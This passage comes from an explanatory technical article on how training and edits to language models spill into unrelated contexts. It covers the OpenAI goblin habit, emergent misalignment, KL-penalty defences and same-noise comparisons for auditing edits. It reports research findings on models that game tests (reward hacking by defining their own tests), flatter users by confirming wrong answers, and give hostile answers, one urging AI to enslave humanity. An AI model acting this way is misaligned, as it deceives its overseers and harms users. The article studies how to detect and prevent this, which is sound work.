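In the first three rows, accuracy fell by 23 to 43 points on the questions used in training. On other questions about the same claims, it fell by no more than 5 points, and in one case it rose. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns and leave the underlying claim in place. In the last two rows, forgetting did spread to the other questions, but with a large loss of general knowledge.

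The models wrote their own answers, but these were often just a letter or "True", so a changed token had little later text to affect. The spread from one set of questions to the other must therefore come almost entirely from shared weights.

Llama probably did not forget the claims, even in those two rows. The questions were multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank with two options, or judgements about an assertion and a reason. Random guessing should get at least a quarter right, but Llama scored 15.4% and 12.8%. It may have learned to avoid the correct option, or to answer in a form that the exact-match test rejects. Penalising "True" makes "False" more likely, so a model can end up asserting the opposite of a claim instead of favouring neither answer. A retrained model would help distinguish these cases, but producing one would mean repeating the original training on a huge collection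 of text.

Scores on the retain sets did not reveal the damage. In the medical test with NPO, Llama's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.2% on claims from related papers and from 82.7% to 94.5% on other details from the same papers, while its MMLU score fell by 17 points. The retain loss trains the model on questions from these sets, so good scores there may only show that it has learned those questions.

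Paul and colleagues also describe a small test of free-form generation, with 50 open-ended questions for OLMo. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the average negative log-probability per token of the target answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59. Despite its name, the test measures the likelihood of given answers and doesn't show what the model would write.

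## Trained habits that appear outside the context they were trained in

Rewarding or penalising a response in one context can change what a model writes in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward intended for one optional ChatGPT personality led several models to mention goblins in unrelated conversations.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it sounded overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that included "because ovens are filthy little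 goblins". OpenAI didn't find the increase alarming at the time.

The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced many of them to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses did. The remaining third came from responses without the Nerdy prompt.

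A request for playful language could explain some of this concentration. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI took outputs generated during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. That figure doesn't show how large the advantage was, but reinforcement learning can turn a small advantage into a strong habit over many updates.

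OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Even so, as training went on, creature mentions increased by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. This is what would happen if training had raised the words' logits by the same amount in both contexts. For a rare word, adding 1.1 to the logit roughly triples the probability wherever it starts. It could go from 0.3% to 0.9% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.004% to 0.012% elsewhere. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither logits nor absolute rates.)

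The habit could also spread through reused text. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a creature word.
3. The model writes that word more often during training.
4. Developers use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the word more likely still.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

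OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI therefore instructed GPT-5.5, in the prompt for its coding agent Codex, never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that the prompt contained this instruction twice.

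An instruction changes the prefix but not the trained weights, so a trained habit can persist despite the instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The trained model still accepted 26.2% of the harmful requests, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

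There seem to be no public counts of how often models after GPT-5.5 mention goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest releases. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's changes to training ended the goblin habit in GPT-6 Astra.

The increase without the Nerdy prompt suggests that the habit spread through shared weights, and reused outputs probably helped carry it into GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't report training a comparison model without the reward or without the reused text, so the size of each contribution is unknown. A changed prefix may also have raised the counts, because a model that has written "goblin" once may extend the metaphor.

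### Recreating the goblins

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a trained habit appears outside the context it was trained in. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that always included the word "Goblin", using a single system prompt, and then asked new questions under other system prompts. They repeated this for every combination of 15 training prompts and four behaviours, which gave 120 fine-tuned models across the two original models.

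How much the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. Training under a prompt called Playful Mentor gave a gap of 61.9 points.

A playful prompt confined the habit here, but OpenAI's playful prompt did not fully confine it. Even so, OpenAI's goblins were far more common under that prompt, and ChatGPT produces so much text that even a very small leak can show up. Earlier training also matters. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt and then trained it again under other prompts, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8.

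They attribute the differences to a *default persona*, the character a model adopts when it has no special instructions. In their account, all prompts share the default persona to some degree, so training under a prompt close to it changes behaviour under all prompts. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's hidden embeddings over 10,000 web texts, with and without each prompt, and calculated the distance between the averages.

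The prompts furthest from the default before training tended to produce the most confined habits. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Zhao and colleagues recommend using this distance only to rank prompts, because it can't predict how far a given habit will spread.

They also changed the distance deliberately, by training the model to respond to web text under Playful Mentor as it would have without a system prompt. Behaviours they later taught under Playful Mentor spread more. The gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy (here, confirming users' wrong answers) but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Closeness to the default therefore seems to matter, though much less for some habits than others.

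### From insecure code to hostile answers

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the article that *Nature* published in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. One answer recommended that AI enslave humanity.

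Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. It surprised specialists too, according to a pre-publication survey of experts reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner, Soligo and colleagues.

How often a trained habit appears outside its training context depends on the model and the training data. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on separate sets of 5,400 examples, then asked it general questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, which counted as misaligned only if they were also coherent. The model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code and 25.3% of the time after training on subtly bad legal advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the larger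 Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%.

Training data can cause broad misalignment without being deliberately harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people posted online. Even the most upvoted answers led to some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted led to more.

The misalignment rates in these studies describe finished answers, so they combine the effects of shared weights and changed prefixes.

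### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn to misbehave in only one domain, but they had to penalise KL divergence on other domains to keep the misbehaviour from spreading. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, learning to misbehave broadly required a smaller change in the weights and was more stable. After a little more training without the penalty, the misbehaviour spread to other domains.

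A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a shared weight w affects every context and a local weight u affects only the training context. The logit of the unwanted behaviour is

$$z_{train}=3w+u,\qquad z_{other}=3w$$

Both weights start at zero, and training has to raise z_train by 1. The smallest change that does this is w = 0.3 and u = 0.1, which has length √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32. It also raises the logit in other contexts by 0.9. Leaving that logit unchanged requires w = 0 and u = 1, a change of length 1, which is about three times as long.

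Gradient descent starting from zero finds the broad solution because the loss is three times as sensitive to w as to u. A strong enough penalty on changes in other contexts would keep w near zero. If the developer then removed the penalty and kept training, 90% of any further increase in the logit would again appear in every context.

The result depends on the invented factor of 3, which makes the shared weight more influential than the local one. One proposal is that the default persona plays the role of the shared weight in real models. Another is that a "toxic" persona does, which the model learned from its original training text and which narrow fine-tuning strengthens. Zhang and colleagues caution that personas may describe the change at a high level without explaining the mechanism.

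They also looked for a narrow solution without a penalty by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. In most cases, misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same or lower loss, and the apparent differences shrank when they sampled more answers. This suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to find a narrow solution by chance. One may still exist, since they varied only the schedule and tried one combination of model and dataset.

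Another explanation is forgetting, meaning that fine-tuning may erode a model's earlier safety training and let older behaviour return. The upvoted chemistry answers fit this explanation, since they contained no obvious lesson in misbehaviour. But if fine-tuning simply restored the model from before its safety training, the fine-tuned model and that earlier model should do well and badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.30 between the two models' scores. Forgetting may contribute, but the new training data must matter as well. Betley and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear, according to Nature Asia's English summary.

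### Keeping training narrow with a KL penalty

To confine a habit to one prompt, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's responses when that prompt is absent:

$$L=L_{task}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[KL\big(p_0(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_0 is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, x is a user's question and s is the default context, which has no added system prompt. Another method tested was *replay*, which adds the original model's answers to questions in the default context to the training data. The table shows the results of training under "You are a helpful assistant". Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

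| | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Reward hacking, training prompt | Reward hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7% | 4.0% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no penalty | 60.1% | 50.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |
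| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7% | 5.4% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Both methods greatly reduced the spread while keeping the habit strong under its own prompt. Their similar results have a simple explanation. For answers y sampled from the original model, the ordinary training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}[\ln p_\theta(y)]=KL(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(p_0)$$

The entropy H(p_0) doesn't depend on the new weights, so replay minimises the same KL divergence, estimated from samples.

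The penalty's effect depends on the text used to compute it. Kaczér and colleagues used the harmful training data itself, so the penalty worked against the behavior being trained as well as its spread to other contexts. They compared this penalty with adding 5% of ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much less well than an aligned model did. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

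| Training data | General questions: no defence | KL penalty | Selected examples | Questions in the training domain: no defence | KL penalty | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 18.2% |

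The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment, but also between 31% and 62% of the behaviour in the training domain, such as bad legal advice. It could also prevent a model from learning a useful skill. When Kaczér and colleagues taught the model algebra with the meanings of the operators switched, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while accuracy with the penalty stayed at or below 1%. The penalty didn't hurt the model's learning of question answering in Faroese, so it may impair learning substantially only when the new task contradicts what the model already does. Each of these scores comes from a single run.

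Computing the penalty on separate text avoids this conflict. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice while penalising changes on about 300 examples of good general behaviour. The penalty confined the bad advice to medicine better than mixing the same examples into the training data did. But the model hadn't written those examples, and some were of doubtful quality, so mixing them in may have taught it their peculiarities. Zhao and colleagues' replay used the original model's own answers and worked about as well as a penalty.

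The reference text also has to resemble the contexts that need protection. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some users in the training data proposed an answer, which was always right, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. On divisor problems, only examples of correcting users about greatest common divisors prevented this, while examples about capital cities did not.

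Zhao and colleagues also used their penalty in reinforcement learning, where Qwen3-4B could cheat on programming problems by defining its own test. Without a penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Penalising changes in the default context reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, 45.4% without it and 38.0% before training, though the runs varied by several points. The penalty prevented the habit even under the training prompt, so this experiment doesn't show that the penalty can confine a learned habit to that prompt.

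A penalty on ordinary conversations might have limited the spread of OpenAI's goblins during Nerdy training, but it wouldn't have stopped developers from putting goblin-filled outputs into the next model's training data.

### When the wording changes but the habit remains

OpenAI's list of creatures illustrates another difficulty, which is that banning one creature's name makes the others more likely. Suppose a model is about to finish the phrase "ovens are filthy little" with "goblins" (0.60), "gremlins" (0.25), "beasts" (0.10) or "messes" (0.05), where the probabilities are invented. After a ban on "goblins", renormalisation raises "gremlins" to 0.625 and "beasts" to 0.25. The ban would look completely successful if we counted only goblins, but the chance of a creature metaphor would have fallen only from 0.95 to 0.875.

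When a word is banned, the model often writes a near-synonym instead, because near-synonyms fit the same prefix and already had much of the remaining probability. It can also write the same word in another form, like the Cyrillic lookalikes in Melcer and colleagues' test or the variants of "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' experiments. These examples show that substitution happens, but few studies seem to have directly measured how often suppressed wording returns as a synonym or respelling.

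Training against a word may make its synonyms less likely or more likely. If "goblin" and "gremlin" have similar unembeddings, moving the hidden embedding away from one lowers the logits of both. FTPO could have the opposite effect because it takes replacements from tokens that were already likely at that point. If "gremlin" is among them and isn't on the banned list, training makes it more likely.

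A longer list of banned words helps only if the problem is the words themselves. Wu and colleagues warn that ban lists can change a model's wording without changing its judgements. A sycophantic assistant that can no longer write "You're absolutely right" can still agree with a false claim. OpenAI's instruction to Codex covered "other animals or creatures" as well as the ones it named, and made an exception for relevant uses. A token ban can't cover such an open-ended category, and it can't make the exception that someone asking Codex to debug a pigeon-racing app would need.

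## Checking whether an edit stayed confined

OpenAI found its goblin habit because a researcher happened to have noticed the word. A developer who has just edited a model can look for side effects more systematically, and can often work out which route they took. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, because they help to interpret the others:

1. Compare the old and new models' next-token probabilities on fixed texts that have nothing to do with the edit.
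2. Have both models write with the same random numbers, and record where their texts first differ.
3. Sample many outputs from each model, and compare how often particular outcomes occur.
4. Search the outputs for differences that nobody predicted.

Comparing probabilities and reusing random numbers both require access to the models' logits. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies has to rely on sampling and searching.

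### Probabilities on fixed texts

The evaluator collects articles, code and conversations unrelated to the edit, runs the original and edited models over them with teacher forcing, and computes the total variation between their next-token distributions at every position. Each model processes each text once, so this takes little compute even for 100,000 positions. Since the prefixes are identical, any difference beyond numerical noise comes from the weights.

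The average total variation can be low even when an edit does serious damage at a few positions. If the total variation is 0.5 at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.005. The evaluator should therefore also look at the largest values and the text around them.

The same measurement can separate renormalisation from other changes at the prefixes where the edit was meant to work. The evaluator removes the edited token from both distributions, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compares the results. In the earlier four-word example, the rescaled distributions are identical after a ban on "spaceship", but differ by a total variation of about 0.10 after training against it.

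This check only covers the prefixes in the collection. Adding some texts that the edited model wrote helps, since they may contain prefixes that human writing doesn't.

### The Gumbel-max trick

Comparing generated texts is harder because two runs of the same model usually produce different text. If "hotel", "tent" and "spaceship" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, two independent draws pick different words 62% of the time.

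Chatzi and colleagues avoided this problem in their test with the *Gumbel-max trick*, which separates the randomness from the model. At each step, the sampler draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary:

$$g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Here u_i is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sampler picks the token with the highest total, ln p_i + g_i. The g_i follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with probability exactly p_i, as in ordinary sampling. Once the g_i are fixed, the choice depends only on the model. *Counterfactual generation* reuses the same g_i after a change to the model or the text, to find out what the model would have written.

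The table shows one set of random numbers and two sizes of penalty on "hotel".

| | Log-probability | Random number | Total | Total with "hotel" lowered by 0.1 | Total with "hotel" lowered by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | −0.693 | 0.40 | −0.293 | −0.393 | −0.593 |
| tent | −1.204 | 0.70 | −0.504 | −0.504 | −0.504 |
| spaceship | −1.609 | 0.10 | −1.509 | −1.509 | −1.509 |
| Choice | | | hotel | hotel | tent |

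"Hotel" starts 0.211 ahead of "tent", so it survives the smaller penalty but not the larger one. (Renormalisation adds the same amount to every log-probability, which can't change the winner, so the table leaves it out.)

With shared random numbers, the chance that the old model p and the new model q both pick token i at the same prefix is

$$P(\text{both pick } i)=\frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(p_j/p_i,\;q_j/q_i\right)}$$

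Adding this up over all tokens gives the chance that the two choices agree. The chance that they differ is therefore at least the total variation TV and at most 2TV/(1 + TV), which is less than twice the total variation. For a penalty on a single token, the chance that they differ equals the total variation. The penalty of 0.3 lowers the probability of "hotel" from 0.50 to 0.426, so it changes the word in 7.4% of draws.

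We can use these limits to check the fixed-text measurements against generated text. If the total variation is 0.01 at every step, between 22% and 39% of 25-token texts should differ somewhere. If many more differ, the generated texts may contain prefixes that the fixed texts didn't cover, or the two runs may have used different sampling settings.

### Generating both versions

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the random numbers from it, because saving a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory. In PyTorch, each state takes only 16 integers. Reusing the initial seed isn't enough when the rerun starts partway through a text, because the generator would start from the wrong point.

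The evaluator then records the first token at which the two texts differ. Both models had the same prefix and random numbers up to that point, so the edit (or numerical noise) must have caused the difference. Later differences can also result from the models having different prefixes.

The evaluator can separate the two causes by giving the old model the new text up to and including the changed token, then letting it continue with the saved random numbers. If it writes what the new model wrote, the changed prefix explains the rest of the difference. If the continuations differ, the edit has also directly affected a later token.

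Chatzi and colleagues made a similar distinction within a single model. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, then changed a person's sex and regenerated the income using the same random numbers. In one version they kept the entries between sex and income fixed, including occupation, and in the other the model regenerated those too. In both versions, most incomes stayed the same or fell when a man was changed to a woman, and most stayed the same or rose when a woman was changed to a man. The changes in income varied more when the model regenerated the entries in between.

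The invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two medians would have missed the effect. An edit can likewise change many individual outputs while leaving an overall statistic unchanged.

### Working out the noise behind an existing text

Often the text already exists and nobody saved the random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw numbers that are consistent with it. At each step of the text:

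1. Draw the winning token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp(z_j), where z_j are the logits. With log-probabilities in place of logits, the shift is zero.
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability, accepting only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total to get its random number.

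The edited model then writes its own version with these numbers.

Suppose the text says "hotel". In one draw, the totals for "hotel", "tent" and "spaceship" might be 0.50, −1.07 and −1.40. Lowering the logit of "hotel" by 1.1 reduces its total to −0.60, which is still the highest. In another draw, the totals might be −0.50, −1.38 and −1.63. The same change reduces the total for "hotel" to −1.60, so "tent" wins.

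Both sets of numbers fit the original text, so one rerun isn't enough to determine what the edited model would have written. Over many draws, "hotel" stays in the text about half the time, because the penalty halves its probability.

### Knowledge editing, steering and instruction tuning

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to the MEMIT fact edits described earlier, to *steering*, which encourages some property by altering a model's internal values as it runs, and to instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions. They used the same Wikipedia prompts for all three.

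The MEMIT edits did best on both measures in an earlier version of the paper. One is the share of the original text before the first difference, and the other is a similarity score from E5, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

| Change | Share of text before the first difference | E5 similarity |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, the Louvre moved to Rome | About 50% | 0.986 |
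| MEMIT, koalas moved to New Zealand | About 50% | 0.976 |
| Steering towards honesty or female biographies | About 30% | 0.863 to 0.873 |
| Instruction tuning | About 24% | 0.870 |

These figures probably overstate the side effects. The formula in the earlier version drew the winning token's random number without taking into account that the token had won. Winning tokens tend to have high random numbers, so this makes their leads too small and the text too easy to change. The later version corrects the formula, but if the code for the earlier experiments used the old one, the texts separated too soon.

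The ranking still looks right. The paper's appendix prints five randomly chosen examples for each modified model. Each MEMIT edit left four of the five continuations unchanged, while steering and instruction tuning changed all five. But instruction tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour broadly, so its low score isn't a failure as it would be for a fact edit.

The koala edit changed only one continuation, which was about a moth. The original model placed the species in "south-eastern Mexico", and the edited model placed it in "south-eastern Switzerland". The texts were identical up to the country, so a changed prefix can't explain the new location. The edit to the koala's habitat seems to have affected the moth's.

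Results were more mixed on text related to the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama 3 towards female biographies and gave it openings from biographies of men. In 52.2% of the new continuations, all the pronouns were female, and in 23.2% they were still male. Academic subjects changed too, with one professor going from teaching marketing, entrepreneurship and management to teaching early childhood education.

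Ravfogel and colleagues point out that once the model writes "she", the original continuation becomes less likely. The steering may also have directly made the new subject more likely. Letting the unsteered model continue after "she" would show how much of the change the pronoun alone causes.

### Limits of same-noise comparisons

What the model would have written depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. *Inverse transform sampling*, a standard alternative, divides the line from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then draws a single random number and chooses the token whose section contains it. With our three words in order, "hotel" has the section from 0 to 0.50, "tent" from 0.50 to 0.80 and "spaceship" from 0.80 to 1.

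If a penalty lowers "hotel" to 0.25, "tent" then runs from 0.25 to 0.70. A random number of 0.75 now selects "spaceship" instead of "tent", although the penalty applied only to "hotel". The penalty changes 35% of choices, compared with 25% under Gumbel-max. Listing "tent" first would reduce this to 25%, and the order of the tokens is arbitrary.

Gumbel-max avoids such changes because of a property called *counterfactual stability*. The choice can move to another token only if that token has gained probability relative to the original choice. Chatzi and colleagues found that texts stayed closer to the originals with Gumbel-max than with inverse transform sampling. Trimming the list of tokens, as top-k sampling does, can break the guarantee, but in their tests, reusing the random numbers still kept texts closer to the originals.

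Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if there are at least three tokens, a sampler that adds independent random numbers from one distribution to the log-probabilities and picks the highest total must use Gumbel numbers. Other kinds of sampler can also be stable and give different answers, so whether a particular story would have ended happily without the edit is partly a matter of convention. The share of all stories that end happily doesn't depend on the choice of sampler.

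Matching the random numbers by position also causes a problem when the edited model adds a word, because it then picks every later word using the random numbers that originally applied to the word after it. The texts may then diverge further even though the added word was harmless.

Edit distance also measures wording instead of meaning. After the first difference, a model may make the same points in other words, which gives a large distance but does no harm. A small edit can also change an important fact. In one of Ravfogel and colleagues' comparisons, instruction tuning changed a man's date of birth from 28 to 24 October, which matters in a biography. It makes sense to record where the texts first differ, then have people or another model judge whether the meaning changed.

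### The numerical noise floor

Even without an edit, reusing saved random numbers doesn't always reproduce a text. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. With ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server that handles several requests together may change the order of its additions as the number of requests changes. This shifts the logits slightly and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

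For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model should always give the same answer at that setting, but it gave 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When they made the calculations independent of the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 answers matched.

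Before comparing the old and new models, the evaluator should run the old model twice, on the same hardware and with the same random numbers, and compare the texts. If 5% of those pairs differ somewhere, then finding that 6% differ between the old and new models is little evidence of a side effect. Numerical noise that shifts the token probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.0001 at each step would make roughly 10 to 18% of 1,000-token texts differ.

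Both models also need the same numerical precision. Developers often compress a model's weights to save memory, and compressing only the new model would introduce differences unrelated to the edit.

### Outcomes over many outputs

The next check is to sample outputs from both models and count the outcomes that matter, such as refusals, loops, false claims or synonyms of a banned word. This directly measures the effect on users, but it needs large samples. With 1,000 outputs from each model and an outcome that occurs about 5% of the time, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a rise from 5% to 6% could easily be chance. If an outcome never appears in 1,000 outputs, its true rate could still be around 0.3%.

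Reusing the random numbers makes the comparison more precise. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, the difference between two independent samples of 1,000 has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the samples share random numbers and the outcome differs in only 20 of the 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

Pairing also helps show how the edit affected the outcomes. The evaluator can separate the pairs in which the old model used the edited token from those in which it didn't. With Gumbel-max sampling, banning the token can't change the second group, because removing a token that wasn't selected leaves the selection the same. If outcomes in that group change by more than the noise floor, the edit to the weights must have changed the model's behaviour in other contexts.

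### Searching for differences nobody predicted

Counting outcomes only finds problems that someone thought to count. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the search for others:

1. They sort prompts into groups on similar topics and have both models answer them.
2. For each group, they give GPT-5 twenty answers from each model and ask it to describe the difference in at most 100 words.
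3. They give a cheaper model this description and a new answer without its source. The cheaper model scores how well the answer fits the description of the old model.
4. They keep the description if the scores distinguish the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.
5. GPT-5 summarises the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

The strength of a description is its *AUC*, the probability that a random answer from the old model scores higher than a random answer from the new one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The method costs about $0.09 per description, or about $18 for the 200 that Pope and colleagues tested for each change, not counting the cost of running the two models.

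To test the method, they instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants to become popular, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They repeated this four times for each persona. In every run, at least one unrelated group of prompts produced a description that identified the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. The rate ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed, to 88% for wanting to influence the world.

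The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94, so these personas were easy to tell apart. The test shows that the method finds large changes, but it is weaker evidence that the method would find the small ones a token edit might cause.

Pope and colleagues then examined three real changes. The first was *reasoning distillation*, in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The second was the insertion of ten facts into Llama 3 8B using ROME, an older method related to MEMIT. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs and rounded.

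| | Prompts about personality and values | Sentence openings from Wikipedia | Questions about common misconceptions | Answers scored per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 | 120 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 | 200 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 | 400 |

Scoring more answers makes a weak difference more likely to pass, so the rows aren't directly comparable. On the personality prompts, distillation produced far more confirmed differences than the ROME edits, despite having fewer answers per description. On the Wikipedia openings, ROME's larger number may be partly due to the extra answers.

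The ROME edits succeeded by the usual measure, raising accuracy on the ten facts from 35.8% to 98.3%. One edit said that a man died in Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another that someone died in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. After the edits, the model often described entertainers as political figures linked to Albania or the USSR. It also answered ordinary prompts as if they were psychological assessments, and endorsed harm or deception more often than before. A conventional test that compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token showed almost no change.

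The Albanian politics is quite convincing evidence of spillover from the edits. It doesn't show which route caused most of it, since one mention of the USSR could lead a model to write a paragraph of politics. Running the same-noise comparison on these prompts would help separate the two routes.

After the Harry Potter unlearning, the model more often left blanks, assigned people the wrong roles or gave vague, invented accounts. These differences were mild, with an average AUC of 0.59, and they may not be reliable. When Pope and colleagues repeated the audit with two other scoring models, the average number of confirmed descriptions per set of prompts fell from 3.3 to 0.3 with one and 0.7 with the other. For the ROME edits, it fell from 29.3 to 14.0 and 16.7, so those findings seem more reliable.

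### What the audit can't detect

Rare habits are the biggest gap. Suppose a share f of the new model's answers contain a habit that the old model never shows. Even if the scoring model always recognises it, the AUC is only

$$AUC=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{f}{2}$$

With 400 answers per description, the strictest version of the test requires an AUC of about 0.60, so a habit would have to appear in about 20% of answers to be detected. With 120 answers, it would have to appear in about 36%. The required AUC falls as more descriptions pass, but the test would still miss a habit as rare as the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models outside the Nerdy personality. A plain comparison of word frequencies over many outputs would be much more likely to find it.

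The audit's findings also depend on its prompts, as the Harry Potter results show. Pope and colleagues limited answers to 112 tokens, so they could have missed loops that begin later. They also didn't test conversations with several turns, where problems could build up, or search for adversarial prompts.

A confirmed description may be wrong in some details. GPT-5 often combined several differences in one description, and one accurate clause can be enough to distinguish the models. The developer still has to read the outputs and test each claim separately.

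### Identifying the route

The table shows the results that would point to each route, assuming that the differences exceed the numerical noise floor.

| Check | Renormalisation | Changed prefix | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities on fixed texts | Where the edit applies, the other tokens gain in proportion | Not detectable, because both models read the same text | Probabilities change on texts unrelated to the edit |
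| Same random numbers | The first difference comes where the old model chose the edited token | The old model, continuing from the changed token, writes what the new model wrote | The first difference comes in an unrelated context |
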